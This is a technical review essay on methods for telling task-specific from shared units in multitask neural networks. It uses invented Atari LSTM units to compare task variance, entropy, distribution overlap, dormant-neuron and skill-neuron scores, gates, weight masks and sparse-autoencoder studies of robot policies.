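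Later studies have adapted the measure. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* calculates variance separately for each period of a task, because a network processes a stimulus differently from how it holds one in memory. In games, the same approach could reveal a unit that Seaquest and Demon Attack share only while the player is dodging. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) measures variance at the last moment of the stimulus in networks trained on 11 tasks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* combines fractional task variance in 20 networks with a test that silences whole clusters in one of them.

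### Entropy in place of a count

Unit 4 looks specific to one game because the firing count has a sharp cut-off at 1%. Entropy uses the same firing fractions without a cut-off. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used it to find neurons in language models that respond mainly to one or two human languages. For each neuron they estimated p_k, the probability that its activation is above zero when the model reads text in language k. They divided these probabilities by their sum to get p′_k, and calculated

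H = −Σ_k p′_k ln p′_k

A neuron that is active in only one language has an entropy H of 0, and one that is equally active in m languages and silent in the rest has an entropy of ln m. The exponential of H can therefore serve as the effective number of languages in which a neuron is active or, for the Atari agents, the effective number of games.

With the Atari firing fractions, unit 4 has an entropy of 1.78 and an effective number of 5.9 games. Units 1, 2, 5 and 6 each have an effective number of 6. Unit 3 has no value because it never reaches the 0.3 threshold.

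Tang and colleagues count any output above zero as active, which would give unit 2 an effective number of 3 and unit 3 an effective number of 6. But this rule does not suit an LSTM layer, where the sign of an output is arbitrary. A unit that outputs +0.9 in one game and −0.1 in the other five would count as active in one game, but an equivalent unit with all its signs reversed would count as active in five.

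Researchers still need thresholds to label the neurons. Tang and colleagues select the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, then assign a neuron to a language if its activation probability for that language exceeds the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in their largest model. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes the method as highly dependent on such thresholds. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), a neuron shared by several languages can also count as specific to each of them.

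Selecting a fixed 1% of units would label about three of the 256 as task-specific in every Atari agent, so it couldn't show whether the uniform-sampling agent had more of them. Comparing the full range of entropies would avoid this problem.

### Do language neurons do what their labels say?

Tang and colleagues tested their labels by setting the selected neurons to zero, which mainly harmed the model's ability to predict text in the matching language. They also had GPT-4 rate a 70-billion-parameter model's answers from 1 to 10. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the score for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Scores in related languages also fell. Without the French neurons, the score dropped from 4.19 to 2.50 in French and from 3.51 to 2.29 in Spanish.

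Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, used a different kind of test and got a very different result. They gave multiple-choice questions to a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. They compared neurons selected by entropy with an equal number of random ones, and with neurons chosen by their own method, which traces the model's output back to the neurons that contributed to it. The table shows accuracy in each language after they switched off the neurons selected for that language.

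| Neurons switched off | English (%) | Chinese (%) | Vietnamese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Selected by entropy | 45.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| Random | 42.5 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Selected by contribution | 34.8 | 33.1 | 22.3 |

Switching off entropy-selected neurons did less damage than switching off random ones in all three languages. The contribution method found neurons that mattered much more for English and Vietnamese, but it did worse than random selection for Chinese. Switching off its "Vietnamese" neurons also lowered the English score by 10.6 percentage points, so they were not exclusive to Vietnamese. The tests have four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model's Chinese and Vietnamese scores could not fall much before reaching that level. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) adds that the study covers only one model family and three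 languages.

The two results may be compatible, because neurons that control which language a model writes in could be essential for producing Chinese text but unimportant for choosing an answer to a Chinese question. Likewise, it would be a mistake in Atari to assume that a unit that identifies Seaquest also helps the network play it.

Part of the problem lies in reducing activity to a yes or no. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of a neuron's activations in each pair of languages. If p_k(v) is the probability density of activation v in language k, the overlap between languages k and l is

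S(k,l) = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_l(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method splits the languages into the two groups with the least overlap and selects neurons for which this overlap is small. In an 8-billion-parameter model, disrupting the single-language neurons selected this way did about five times as much damage per neuron to the matching language as disrupting those selected by entropy. The difference was clearest for English, where disrupting the neurons selected by entropy had no measurable effect but disrupting those selected by overlap did substantial damage. Some of the English neurons selected by overlap have negative activations, which count as inactive under the entropy method.

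For comparison, the same study tests a method similar to the firing count, which labels a neuron as shared if its activation probability exceeds a threshold in more than one language. For the four most common groups of languages, this method selected 1,329 neurons and the overlap method selected 465. Disrupting the overlap method's neurons did about seven times as much damage per neuron to performance in the group's languages. At least in this model, similar distributions are therefore better evidence of a functional group than activation probabilities that exceed a threshold in more than one language.

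For the invented units, overlap correctly separates unit 2's two groups of games, because +0.8 and −0.8 never coincide. Unit 4's overlap between Star Gunner and any other game is 0.996, so the unit looks shared. Units 1, 3, 5 and 6 all have an overlap of 1.

A unit's label can also name the wrong property. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used entropy to find neurons for languages such as Hindi, then repeated the search with the same sentences written in the Latin alphabet. Typically, fewer than 30% of the neurons found in either search were found in both. Shuffling the words changed the selection much less. Many "Hindi" neurons therefore seem to respond to the script rather than the language. A unit that fires only in Seaquest might likewise respond to the colour of the water, which researchers could test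 by changing the game's colours.

Even correctly labeled neurons may not be useful for improving a model. According to *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), fine-tuning a model's language neurons did not improve its performance on a reasoning task, and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results.

### Activity relative to the layer

A fixed threshold of 0.3 means different things in layers with typically large and typically small outputs. The dormant-neuron score, which Sokar and Agarwal introduced for single-task agents, avoids this problem. It divides a unit's average absolute output by the layer's average, the same ratio that *STAIRS-Former* uses, so doubling every output in the layer leaves the scores unchanged. A unit is dormant if its score is at most a threshold τ.

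If a layer contained only the six invented units, their scores would be 1.43, 2.29, 0.72, 0.02, 0.77 and 0.77. Unit 3 no longer looks unused, which corrects one of the firing profile's errors. Unit 4 now counts as dormant, even though it may detect a rare and important event. Calculating the score separately for each game makes unit 4 falsely look task-specific again. At τ = 0.025, one of the thresholds that Sokar and Agarwal use, it is dormant in five games and active only in Star Gunner.

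Sokar and Agarwal removed dormant neurons during training and found no effect on the agent's performance. Their analysis used τ = 0, so it covered only neurons with no activity on the sampled inputs. It does not show that rarely active units, such as unit 4, are dispensable.

The score can also miss units that have stopped doing anything useful. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that a tanh unit stuck near its limit does not count as dormant, because its activity is high. An LSTM unit stuck at 0.95 would be one of the most active in its layer. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) found that, in newer network designs, the size of a neuron's activation often does not reflect its capacity to learn. Resetting neurons with low scores did not restore learning in three tasks in which a simulated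 dog stands, walks or runs.

Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, applied the score to multitask agents as a measure of the whole network's health. They trained agents on sets of three, five and seven grid-world tasks and on ten robot-arm tasks, and tested whether removing or rewiring connections during training would preserve the agents' ability to learn. Agents trained this way had fewer dormant neurons and often performed better, although the benefit depended on the network's design. The researchers treat dormancy as a correlate of learning ability and do not claim that it causes the difference in performance. Their percentages of dormant neurons don't show which tasks use the active ones.

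Shifting goals could make dormancy a particular problem for multitask agents. In an image-recognition network that Sokar and Agarwal trained, the number of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed and rose when the researchers reshuffled them during training. Switching between games also changes what a network must predict, but each game keeps the same rules, so the effect may be weaker.

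### Activity when the agent succeeds

None of these measures takes account of how well the agent is doing. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a score that does. Let a_j(t) be the activity of neuron j at step t, and let q(t) measure the agent's success. In the robot-arm tasks of the Meta-World benchmark, q is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. In Atari games it depends on the total reward for the episode. The method first averages both quantities over T steps:

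ā_j = (1/T) Σ_t a_j(t)  and  q̄ = (1/T) Σ_t q(t)

It then finds how often the neuron and the agent are on the same side of their averages:

Acc_j = share of steps at which a_j(t) > ā_j and q(t) > q̄ are both true or both false

Score_j = max(Acc_j, 1 − Acc_j)

The last line allows high scores for neurons that are less active than usual when the agent succeeds. Scores range from 0.5 to 1. Lan and colleagues call the neurons with the highest scores "RL skill neurons".

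Lan and colleagues tested the score in agents that learned tasks one after another, going through each sequence twice. The Meta-World experiments used three pairs of tasks and two sequences of four. The Atari experiments used Pong followed by Bowling, and Bank Heist followed by Alien. They ran each experiment with three random seeds. When an agent moved to a new task, they protected its skill neurons by multiplying the updates to their incoming weights by 0.2(1 − Score_j), so a neuron with a score of 0.8 received 4% of the normal update. The agents also replayed some experience from earlier tasks.

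As a control, Lan and colleagues protected random neurons instead. The success rates below are averages over all the tasks learned so far, measured after each stage of training.

| Meta-World sequence | Skill neurons protected | Random neurons protected |
|---|---|---|
| Open window, then close window | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.78 ± 0.09 |
| Open drawer, then close drawer | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.26 |
| Press button, then open window | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.72 ± 0.01 |

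In the last sequence, replaying old experience without protecting any neurons gave 0.70, so protecting random neurons added almost nothing. Most of the gain came from choosing neurons by their scores. This is better evidence than a plot of activity because the selection improved an outcome that the scores did not directly measure. With only three seeds, the size of the benefit is uncertain, especially for the drawer tasks, where results with random neurons varied widely.

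On the Atari sequences, the full method had an average return of 0.87 for Pong and Bowling, compared with 0.66 for the best of seven other methods, and 0.57 compared with 0.48 for Bank Heist and Alien. These comparisons test the whole method, including replay, so they give less information about the choice of neurons.

The control shows that the selected neurons are useful as a group, but an individual neuron can score highly without contributing to success. For example, a neuron that detects an open drawer will be active whenever the agent has opened it, even if the neuron plays no part in moving the arm.

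The formula also favours inactive neurons when success is common. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of steps. A constant neuron is never above its average, so it matches only the failed steps and gets an Acc of 0.1 and a score of 0.9. A neuron that is above average on 80% of successful steps and 20% of failed ones scores only 0.8. Averaging the accuracy on successful steps and the accuracy on failed steps would fix this, giving 0.5 for the constant neuron and 0.8 for the informative one.

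For the invented units, suppose half the steps in each game come from episodes with above-average rewards. Units 1, 2 and 3 then score 0.5. Units 5 and 6 can score from 0.5 to 0.8, depending on how closely their activity follows success, so the score may not separate them. Unit 4 is active so rarely that it cannot score above 0.512 in any game, even if each response saves the agent.

An analyst could look for shared units by calculating the score for each game and counting how often a unit is in the top 20%, the proportion that Lan and colleagues found best for protecting skills. With six games, about 25 of 256 units would qualify in at least three by chance if the top units in each game were independent of those in the others. Wang and colleagues sort the most important neurons for four tasks into 15 groups, one for every possible combination of tasks, which keeps more information than a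 count. Six games would have 63 such groups, and units with the same count could belong to very different ones.

Lan and colleagues' agents learned their tasks in sequence, which may also have affected the results. The 2019 work on task variance suggests that sequential learning changes how many units two tasks share, so the proportion of shared skill neurons may be different in agents that switch between games throughout training.

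### A gate that the agent learns

Some networks contain a component that sorts units as part of its normal operation. AlKhamissi and colleagues used such a component to find their two classes of unit, one for knowledge shared across tasks and one for the current task. Their agent must discover which of two objects gives a reward. The same problem can return in a later episode, along with a cue that identifies it. At the end of each episode the agent stores the memory of its LSTM layer, and when it sees the cue again it retrieves this stored memory, m_t. A reinstatement gate, r_t, controls how much of it returns to each unit:

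r_t = σ(W_rx x_t + W_rh h_{t−1} + b_r)

c_t = i_t·c̃_t + f_t·c_{t−1} + r_t·tanh(m_t)

Here x_t is the layer's input, W_rx, W_rh and b_r are learned weights and constants, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The other terms are the same as in an ordinary LSTM.

AlKhamissi and colleagues trained 50 networks with 256 LSTM units each and analysed the best 30. The gates settled at stable values that did not depend on the episode. About 25% of units had gates that stayed open (values of at least 0.9). These are the task-specific units, which they call episodic. About 30% had gates that stayed closed (values below 0.1). These are the shared units, which they call abstract. The remaining 45% or so fell in between, so the two classes are the ends of a range.

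They tested the distinction by setting the memories of groups of units to zero. Removing the units with open gates lowered performance on the first choice in a returning problem by 30%, but had little effect on how quickly the agent moved to the starting position, a skill it needs in every episode. Removing units from the closed end made the agent slower to reach that position, as expected, but also gradually worsened its first choice. The abstract units therefore contribute to both parts of the task.

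The gate needs no activity threshold and reflects what helped the agent during training. However, a closed gate shows only that restoring a unit's old memory was not useful, which would also be true of a unit that does nothing. The method can't classify units in the original Atari networks because they have no gate, and adding one would mean training new agents.

### Comparing the measures

None of these measures reliably separates unit 5, which responds to unrelated events, from unit 6, which always responds to a threat. Real networks may have the same problem. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* tested neurons that matter for both helpfulness and harmlessness, using activations from models each trained on only one of the two goals. The same shared neurons could push the joint model in opposite directions, depending on which model the activations came from.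 The researchers conclude that the two goals conflict in these neurons rather than reuse the same features.

Among the other four units, task variance identifies the two constants, and overlap identifies the unit whose sign separates the games. Both measures show that unit 4 behaves almost the same way in all six games.

In the table, the task variance row gives the largest fractional difference between any two games, and the overlap row gives the smallest overlap between any two. A dash means the measure has no value for that unit.

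| Measure | Fault it repairs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What the unit does* | | *Constant* | *Separates two groups of games* | *Constant* | *Responds rarely in all games* | *Responds to unrelated events* | *Detects threats* |
| Firing count | | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Fractional task variance | Constants look general | – | – | – | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
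| Effective number of games (entropy) | Sharp cut-off at 1% | 6 | 6 | – | 5.9 | 6 | 6 |
| Distribution overlap | Sign and size of output lost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.996 | 1 | 1 |
| Dormant-neuron score | Same threshold for every layer | 1.43 | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Goal-linked score | No link to success | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.5–0.8 |
| Reinstatement gate | Analyst must choose an activity threshold | – | – | – | – | – | – |

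## Can sharing be read from single units at all?

Firing counts, turn-off analysis, task variance and entropy all score one unit at a time. But a network can also store a feature as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of outputs across many units. If h is the list of all the layer's outputs, the strength of a feature with direction d is

d·h = Σ_j d_j·h_j

A feature that occupies a single unit is the special case in which one d_j is 1 and the rest are 0.

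One unit can also take part in several features. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and people who study artificial networks call such a unit polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (2025) gives the example of a language-model unit that responds to both French negations and HTML tags. A related idea, superposition, is that a network can store more features than it has units. A layer of 256 units has at most 256 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in 256 dimensions is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, so a feature of strength 1 disturbs the reading of another by about 0.06. These disturbances add up when many features are active at once, so superposition works best for features that rarely occur together.

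Features specific to one game never occur at the same time as features specific to another. A multitask network could therefore use one unit for unrelated features in six games with little loss of performance, and the unit would fire in all six. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) raises the same concern about robot-control policies, in which a single dimension of the network's activity may represent several features.

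### Two tasks that use the same units but share no feature

Suppose a layer has two units, with activations h₁ and h₂. In task A, the network tracks whether an enemy is in range (x = +1 or −1), which controls the score for "shoot". In task B, it tracks whether the way ahead is open (y = +1 or −1), which controls the score for "up". The "shoot" score is h₁ + h₂, and the "up" score is h₁ − h₂.

| Task | Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Shoot" score | "Up" score |
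|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x = +1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| A | x = −1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| B | y = +1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | y = −1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.2 |

Tasks A and B use the same two units but share no feature. Task A uses the direction (1, 1) and task B uses (1, −1), which are perpendicular because 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. The units' firing profiles still look completely task-general, because both units fire at every step of both tasks.

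The other single-unit measures don't help. If +1 and −1 are equally common, each unit has the same distribution of outputs in both tasks, so task variance, entropy and distribution overlap all show no difference. Turn-off analysis shows no difference either. Setting unit 1 to zero halves the "shoot" signal in task A and adds an error of the same size to the "up" score. In task B it has the same effect with the two actions swapped.

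Unit 1 meets Sharma and colleagues' definition of a task-agnostic unit because both tasks depend on it equally. But the network hasn't necessarily learned a feature that both tasks use.

The tasks differ in how the units vary together. The units' outputs have a correlation of +1 in task A and −1 in task B, which separate firing profiles don't show. Measuring (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 instead of h₁ and h₂ would give two quantities that each fire in only one task.

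Single-unit measures can also miss sharing. If a feature of length 2 is spread evenly over 256 units, each unit's output is only 0.125, so none of them would fire, even if all six games used the feature.

A unit's silence during a task is harder to misinterpret than its firing, because a unit whose output stays at zero throughout a task contributes to none of the directions the task uses. Mixed selectivity is therefore a greater problem for claims about task-general units than for claims about task-specific ones. The 0.3 threshold makes silence less reliable evidence, though, because an LSTM unit that never fires may still have outputs well away from zero.

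### Do LSTM gates favour single units?

In a layer that only multiplies and adds, single units have no special status. If R is a rotation, replacing the outputs h with Rh and the next weights W with WRᵀ leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so any set of perpendicular directions would describe the layer equally well. An LSTM layer is different because each gate acts on one unit. Each unit also has a private memory cell, as *Persistence pays off* (2018) points out. The gates also seem to account for much of the layer's performance. In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) separated the gates from the simple recurrent network inside an LSTM and found that the gates alone did as well as the full LSTM in most of their tests.

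Gates give the network a reason to store some features in separate units. Suppose two memory cells hold a mixture of two features, with c₁ = x + y and c₂ = x − y, and forget gates f₁ and f₂ multiply them. Adding the cells to recover x gives

(f₁ + f₂)x + (f₁ − f₂)y

Removing x from this sum requires setting both gates to zero, which also erases y. If x and y each had their own cell, the network could forget one and keep the other.

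This reason applies only to features that the agent needs to remember at the same time. The agent never has to forget something about Seaquest while remembering something about Crazy Climber. Gates may therefore separate features within a game while unrelated features from different games still share units, and it is this sharing across games that makes a firing profile misleading.

The best evidence that single units can be meaningful in a gated agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game through reinforcement learning. The agent has three gated layers of 32 channels each, where a channel is one unit repeated at every square of the board. The researchers could read the agent's plan directly from single channels. For example,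 high activity at a square in one of the "right" channels means the agent will push a box right from that square.

They then changed the channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time with the channels for box movements, compared with 82.5% for a linear probe, which finds a direction across many channels. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the same agent, reports that features from a sparse autoencoder identified actions less accurately than single channels, scoring 5.9% lower on average. Linear probes did about as well as single channels.

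Of the 96 channels, 29 combined two or more directions of movement, and the researchers found no clear meaning for another 21, so just over half were mixed or unexplained. The agent also plays only one game, so studying it can't show what happens when several games compete for the same channels. Comparing it with an otherwise similar network without gates would help show whether the gates make the channels readable.

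### Which weights do the tasks share?

Liu and colleagues looked for sharing among weights instead of units. They froze a trained network and learned a mask for each task, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and removes the others. Each weight w_i has a trainable number l_i, and the mask keeps the weight if σ(l_i), which lies between 0 and 1, is above 0.5. Training minimises

(Q − Q_masked)² + λ Σ_i σ(l_i)

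averaged over states. Q is the full network's estimate of future reward for an action, and Q_masked is the masked network's estimate. The first term preserves the estimates, and the second favours removing weights.

They applied the method to a simple grid world, where the agent collects objects of a given colour, and to the underwater simulation, where colours represent species.

| | Grid world (%) | Underwater (%) |
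|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 12.82 | 33.37 |
| Remaining weights that all tasks use | 96.84 | 98.23 |
| Remaining weights specific to one task | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Task-specific weights that come from the task label | 81.25 | 85.46 |

Masks would solve the two-unit example by showing that the tasks use different weights even though they use the same units. In task A the two weights to "up" cancel, so a mask can remove both, and in task B it can remove both weights to "shoot". This works because each action depends on only one of the two directions. If the units instead fed another hidden layer that mixed features in the same way, both tasks could need every weight between the layers and still share no feature.

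A small share of task-specific weights also doesn't mean that the tasks involve nearly the same computation. The weights from the task label shift the input to the first hidden layer, which can change how that layer's units respond to the other inputs. A few such weights could switch the network between quite different behaviours.

Within each environment, the tasks differed mainly in which coloured object the agent had to find, so extensive sharing is unsurprising. The full underwater network also performed poorly, with similar results on every task. Its masks did not cause a marked drop in performance even on tasks they were not trained for, so the network may have had little specialisation to reveal. In the grid world, masks generally worked best on the tasks they were trained for, although the mask for blue objects was weaker and less consistent. The percentages also depend on λ, since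 a larger penalty removes more weights.

Masking does not always show high sharing. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, who also learned masks over the weights of trained networks but found much less sharing, with most subnetworks not reused across tasks. The difference could come from the tasks, the networks or how the researchers trained the masks.

### What do whole groups of units show?

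Some agents have task-dependent groups of units by design. Iyer and colleagues (2022) gave an agent "active dendrites", extra inputs that strengthen or weaken each unit according to the current task. Only the most active units in a layer keep their outputs, and the rest are set to zero. On ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, the sets of active units were distinct but overlapped. Units outside a task's set output zero, so these differences are easier to interpret than differences in LSTM firing. The overlap is still ambiguous, because two tasks can use the same unit for different features. The design also encourages distinct sets, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary LSTM agent would develop them.

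Another approach is to look for directions in the activity of the whole layer. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of recordings varies most. For the Atari agents, an analyst could find the k main directions in game i, put them in the columns of a matrix U_i, and calculate what share of the variance in game l lies along them:

S(i,l) = tr(U_iᵀ C_l U_i) / tr(C_l)

Here C_l is the covariance matrix of the 256 outputs in game l, which records how each pair of units varies together. The operator tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries. In the two-unit example with k = 1, the share is 0, which correctly shows that the tasks use different directions. For 20 random directions among 256, the expected share is about 8%, so a much higher value would suggest that the games use some of the same directions.

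The recordings from firing analysis contain all the data this calculation needs, but ten episodes per game may be too few. The covariance matrix has 32,896 distinct entries, and 10,000 steps may carry only as much information as 200 independent ones. Even a reliable result would be limited, because activity that varies a lot may have little effect on the agent's actions, and the network can use the same direction for different things in two games.

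Dynamical analysis examines how activity moves through these directions over time. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* found that networks trained on many short tasks reuse patterns of movement. For example, tasks that require remembering a position on a circle use the same ring of stable states. When the units' outputs could not be negative, separate clusters of units produced these patterns. LSTM outputs can be negative, so shared patterns in the Atari agents might not correspond to separate clusters, and a ranking of single units could miss them.

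Population analysis doesn't always reveal what a network is doing. The soup-delivery agents in *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent* also have 256 LSTM units. At some target durations, the units' oscillation frequencies seemed to match the agents' timing, but the researchers found no clear evidence of an internal timer. They also trained the single-task and dual-task agents separately, so comparing the two doesn't show how one network shares its activity between tasks.

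### Which features recur in robot policies?

Sparse autoencoders look for useful directions automatically. They reconstruct a layer's activity h as a weighted sum:

h ≈ Σ_j z_j·d_j

Each d_j is the direction of one feature, and z_j is its strength. In 2026 several teams applied autoencoders to vision-language-action models, which control a robot based on camera images and a written instruction. These models start from networks trained on images and text, then learn robot control mainly by imitating demonstrations. The Atari agents learned from reward, so the two kinds of network may differ in how much they share across tasks.

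Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, studied two such models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, after fine-tuning on demonstrations. They measured each feature's episode coverage, the share of episodes in which it is active at least once. This is similar to the firing count, but it is measured for directions instead of units and across episodes instead of games. They also measured how often a feature switches on, how strong it becomes and how long it stays active. They classed features as general if they respond to the same kind of event in many episodes, and as memorized if they are tied to a particular scene, episode or narrow version of a task. For each dataset, they labelled 30 features by hand, half general and half memorized, and then trained a classifier to sort the rest.

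A few features recurred across the tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark:

- One is active when the robot grasps or places an object. It switches on twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two.
- Another is active while the robot carries an object, and grows stronger as the robot approaches the goal.
- A third is active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it.
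- A fourth is active near the end of the task, mainly when the robot places the last object.

All four features were active in more than 99% of episodes. The researchers also tested two of them by adding each feature's direction to the model's activity in three tasks. Adding the pre-grasp direction made the robot hover over the object without picking it up. Adding the carrying direction made it skip the grasp and go straight to the goal. Each direction had a similar effect in different tasks, which is much stronger evidence of a shared feature than activity alone.

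Most features did not recur in this way. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, applied a similar analysis to seven robot policies, some of which also predict how the scene will change. Their results for π0.5 were very different from those of Swann and colleagues:

| Study | Policy and data | Part of the network | Memorized features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swann and colleagues | OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | Language-model layers | 99.6 |
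| Swann and colleagues | π0.5, LIBERO | Vision-language layers | 97.4 |
| Swann and colleagues | π0.5, DROID | Vision-language layers | 89.2 |
| Mai and colleagues | π0.5, LIBERO | Current image | 64.1 |
| Mai and colleagues | π0.5, LIBERO | Action | 44.4 |
| Mai and colleagues | X-VLA, LIBERO | Current image | 99.4 |
| Mai and colleagues | X-VLA, LIBERO | Action | 36.5 |

The two studies used different layers, measures and labels, so the share of memorized features isn't a fixed property of a policy. Even within X-VLA, that share ranges from 36.5% to 99.4%. Mai and colleagues describe their labels as weak and their evidence as associative.

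Swann and colleagues argue that larger and more varied training data produces more general features. Their comparison of π0.5 on LIBERO (130 tasks) and DROID (1,545 tasks) supports this. Their comparison of OpenVLA and π0.5 is less informative because both the model and the data change. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of demonstrations may also encourage memorization, since the model sees the same episodes repeatedly. An Atari agent generates new episodes as it learns, so these percentages are a poor guide to what its LSTM layer would contain.

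Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, looked for task-specific behaviour by recording a policy's activity during one task and inserting it while the policy attempted another. π0.5 then followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though the camera showed the second scene. They conclude that the policy stores movements as fixed positions in the workspace. But they replaced the activity at every action position in layers 16 and 17, the last two layers of the part that generates movements. The current scene could then have little effect on the action, so we would expect the robot to repeat that path even if earlier layers contained features shared across tasks.

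Their search for individual features has a different bias. They compare each feature's activity in tasks with and without a concept, then multiply the difference by how often the feature is active. A rare but important feature, such as a warning that something has gone wrong, would rank low.

An autoencoder can also miss information that the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the robot. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a set of discrete values, so a small error can change the choice, and the effects build up over an episode. π0.5, which produces continuous movements, still succeeded at least 95% of the time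 whichever of the tested layers was replaced. A list of OpenVLA's features may therefore leave out small differences in activity that strongly affect its behaviour.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* uses no autoencoder. It identifies directions for how fast and which way a robot moves by relating activity in the feedforward layers to the model's vocabulary. Changing activity along these directions altered the behaviour of π0 and OpenVLA in simulation and on a physical robot.

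Even a single direction may be too small a unit of analysis. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined seven quantities in MolmoBot, another robot policy, and found that most need several dimensions. The gripper and target positions each occupy a three-dimensional space. Distance to the target is one number, but the policy represents it along two nearly perpendicular directions (cosine 0.04), one for distances above 15 centimetres and the other for the final approach. Removing the directions for long distances made those distances almost impossible to read from the network but left short ones readable. A task that mostly involves moving across the table and one that mostly involves fine positioning could therefore appear to share no feature, even though both depend on the distance to the target.

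## Do shared units show that the agent has learned something general?

A multitask agent can be general in three senses. It can do well on every task it was trained on, it can do so using features that each serve several tasks (shared computation), and what it has learned can help with tasks it has never seen (transfer). Doing well on the training tasks doesn't guarantee shared computation, and shared computation doesn't guarantee transfer.

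Sharma and colleagues measured performance on the training games directly, but their evidence for shared computation is indirect and comes from firing plots and turn-off heatmaps. No agent played a game outside its own task set, so they didn't test transfer. In the conference version, they assume that the agent has access to all its games throughout training.

The preprint, however, introduces multitask learning as a response to models that "fail to generalize to an unseen task". The conference version replaces this phrase with the objection that such models need a separate network for each task, which is closer to the problem the experiments address.

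Both versions also describe a "second level of generalization", in which the researchers tuned the training settings on one set of six games and reused them on the other sets. The settings carried over well. Even when the researchers doubled A5C's target scores without retuning, its clipped mean score rose from 0.601 to 0.630 on MT2 and from 0.646 to 0.725 on MT3. UA4C was less robust, failing to learn two of the six games in MT1 when the researchers replaced its targets with human scores. But these results are all about training methods, because the researchers trained a new network for each task set.

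### The argument from network size

The best reason to believe that the agents share computation is that a network no larger than a single-game one handled up to 12 games. On the two 12-game sets, the active-sampling agents A5C, UA4C and EA4C had clipped mean scores between 0.587 and 0.756.

If such a network divided its units evenly among the 12 games and kept the groups separate, each game would have about five of the 64 filters in each convolutional layer and 21 of the 256 units in each later layer. Its share of the weights would be even smaller, because two layers of 256 units have 65,536 connections between them and two groups of 21 have 441, less than 1% as many. It would be surprising if 12 networks of that size could play 12 Atari games this well, so some sharing is plausible.

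Nobody appears to have checked how well a network of that size plays. Training single-game agents with five filters per layer and 21 LSTM units would test this with little compute. The argument from size would fail if these agents matched the 12-game agent on most games. If they did much worse, the 12-game agent would almost certainly be sharing something between games.

Even then, the sharing might be in the visual filters rather than the LSTM layer. The 21-game set does not strengthen the argument either, because its larger network was slightly less crowded than the 12-game networks.

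### Broad firing and good scores can come apart

UA4C's poor result on the 21-game set suggests that broad firing isn't enough for good performance. EA4C had the same architecture and amount of training, and Sharma and colleagues describe its units as firing just as broadly, but it played far better. On the geometric mean, which penalises very low scores heavily, EA4C scored 0.616 and UA4C scored 0.144.

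A network doesn't need more sharing to score well. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained agents that plan with a learned model of the game. When one fully shared network, UniZero, learned eight Atari games together, it mastered Pong, but its performance on Seaquest collapsed after early progress. The researchers then replaced some shared layers with a mixture of experts, a set of parallel subnetworks and a router that sends each input to a few of them. This helped more than any other change they tried. Giving the network information about which game it was playing made little lasting difference.

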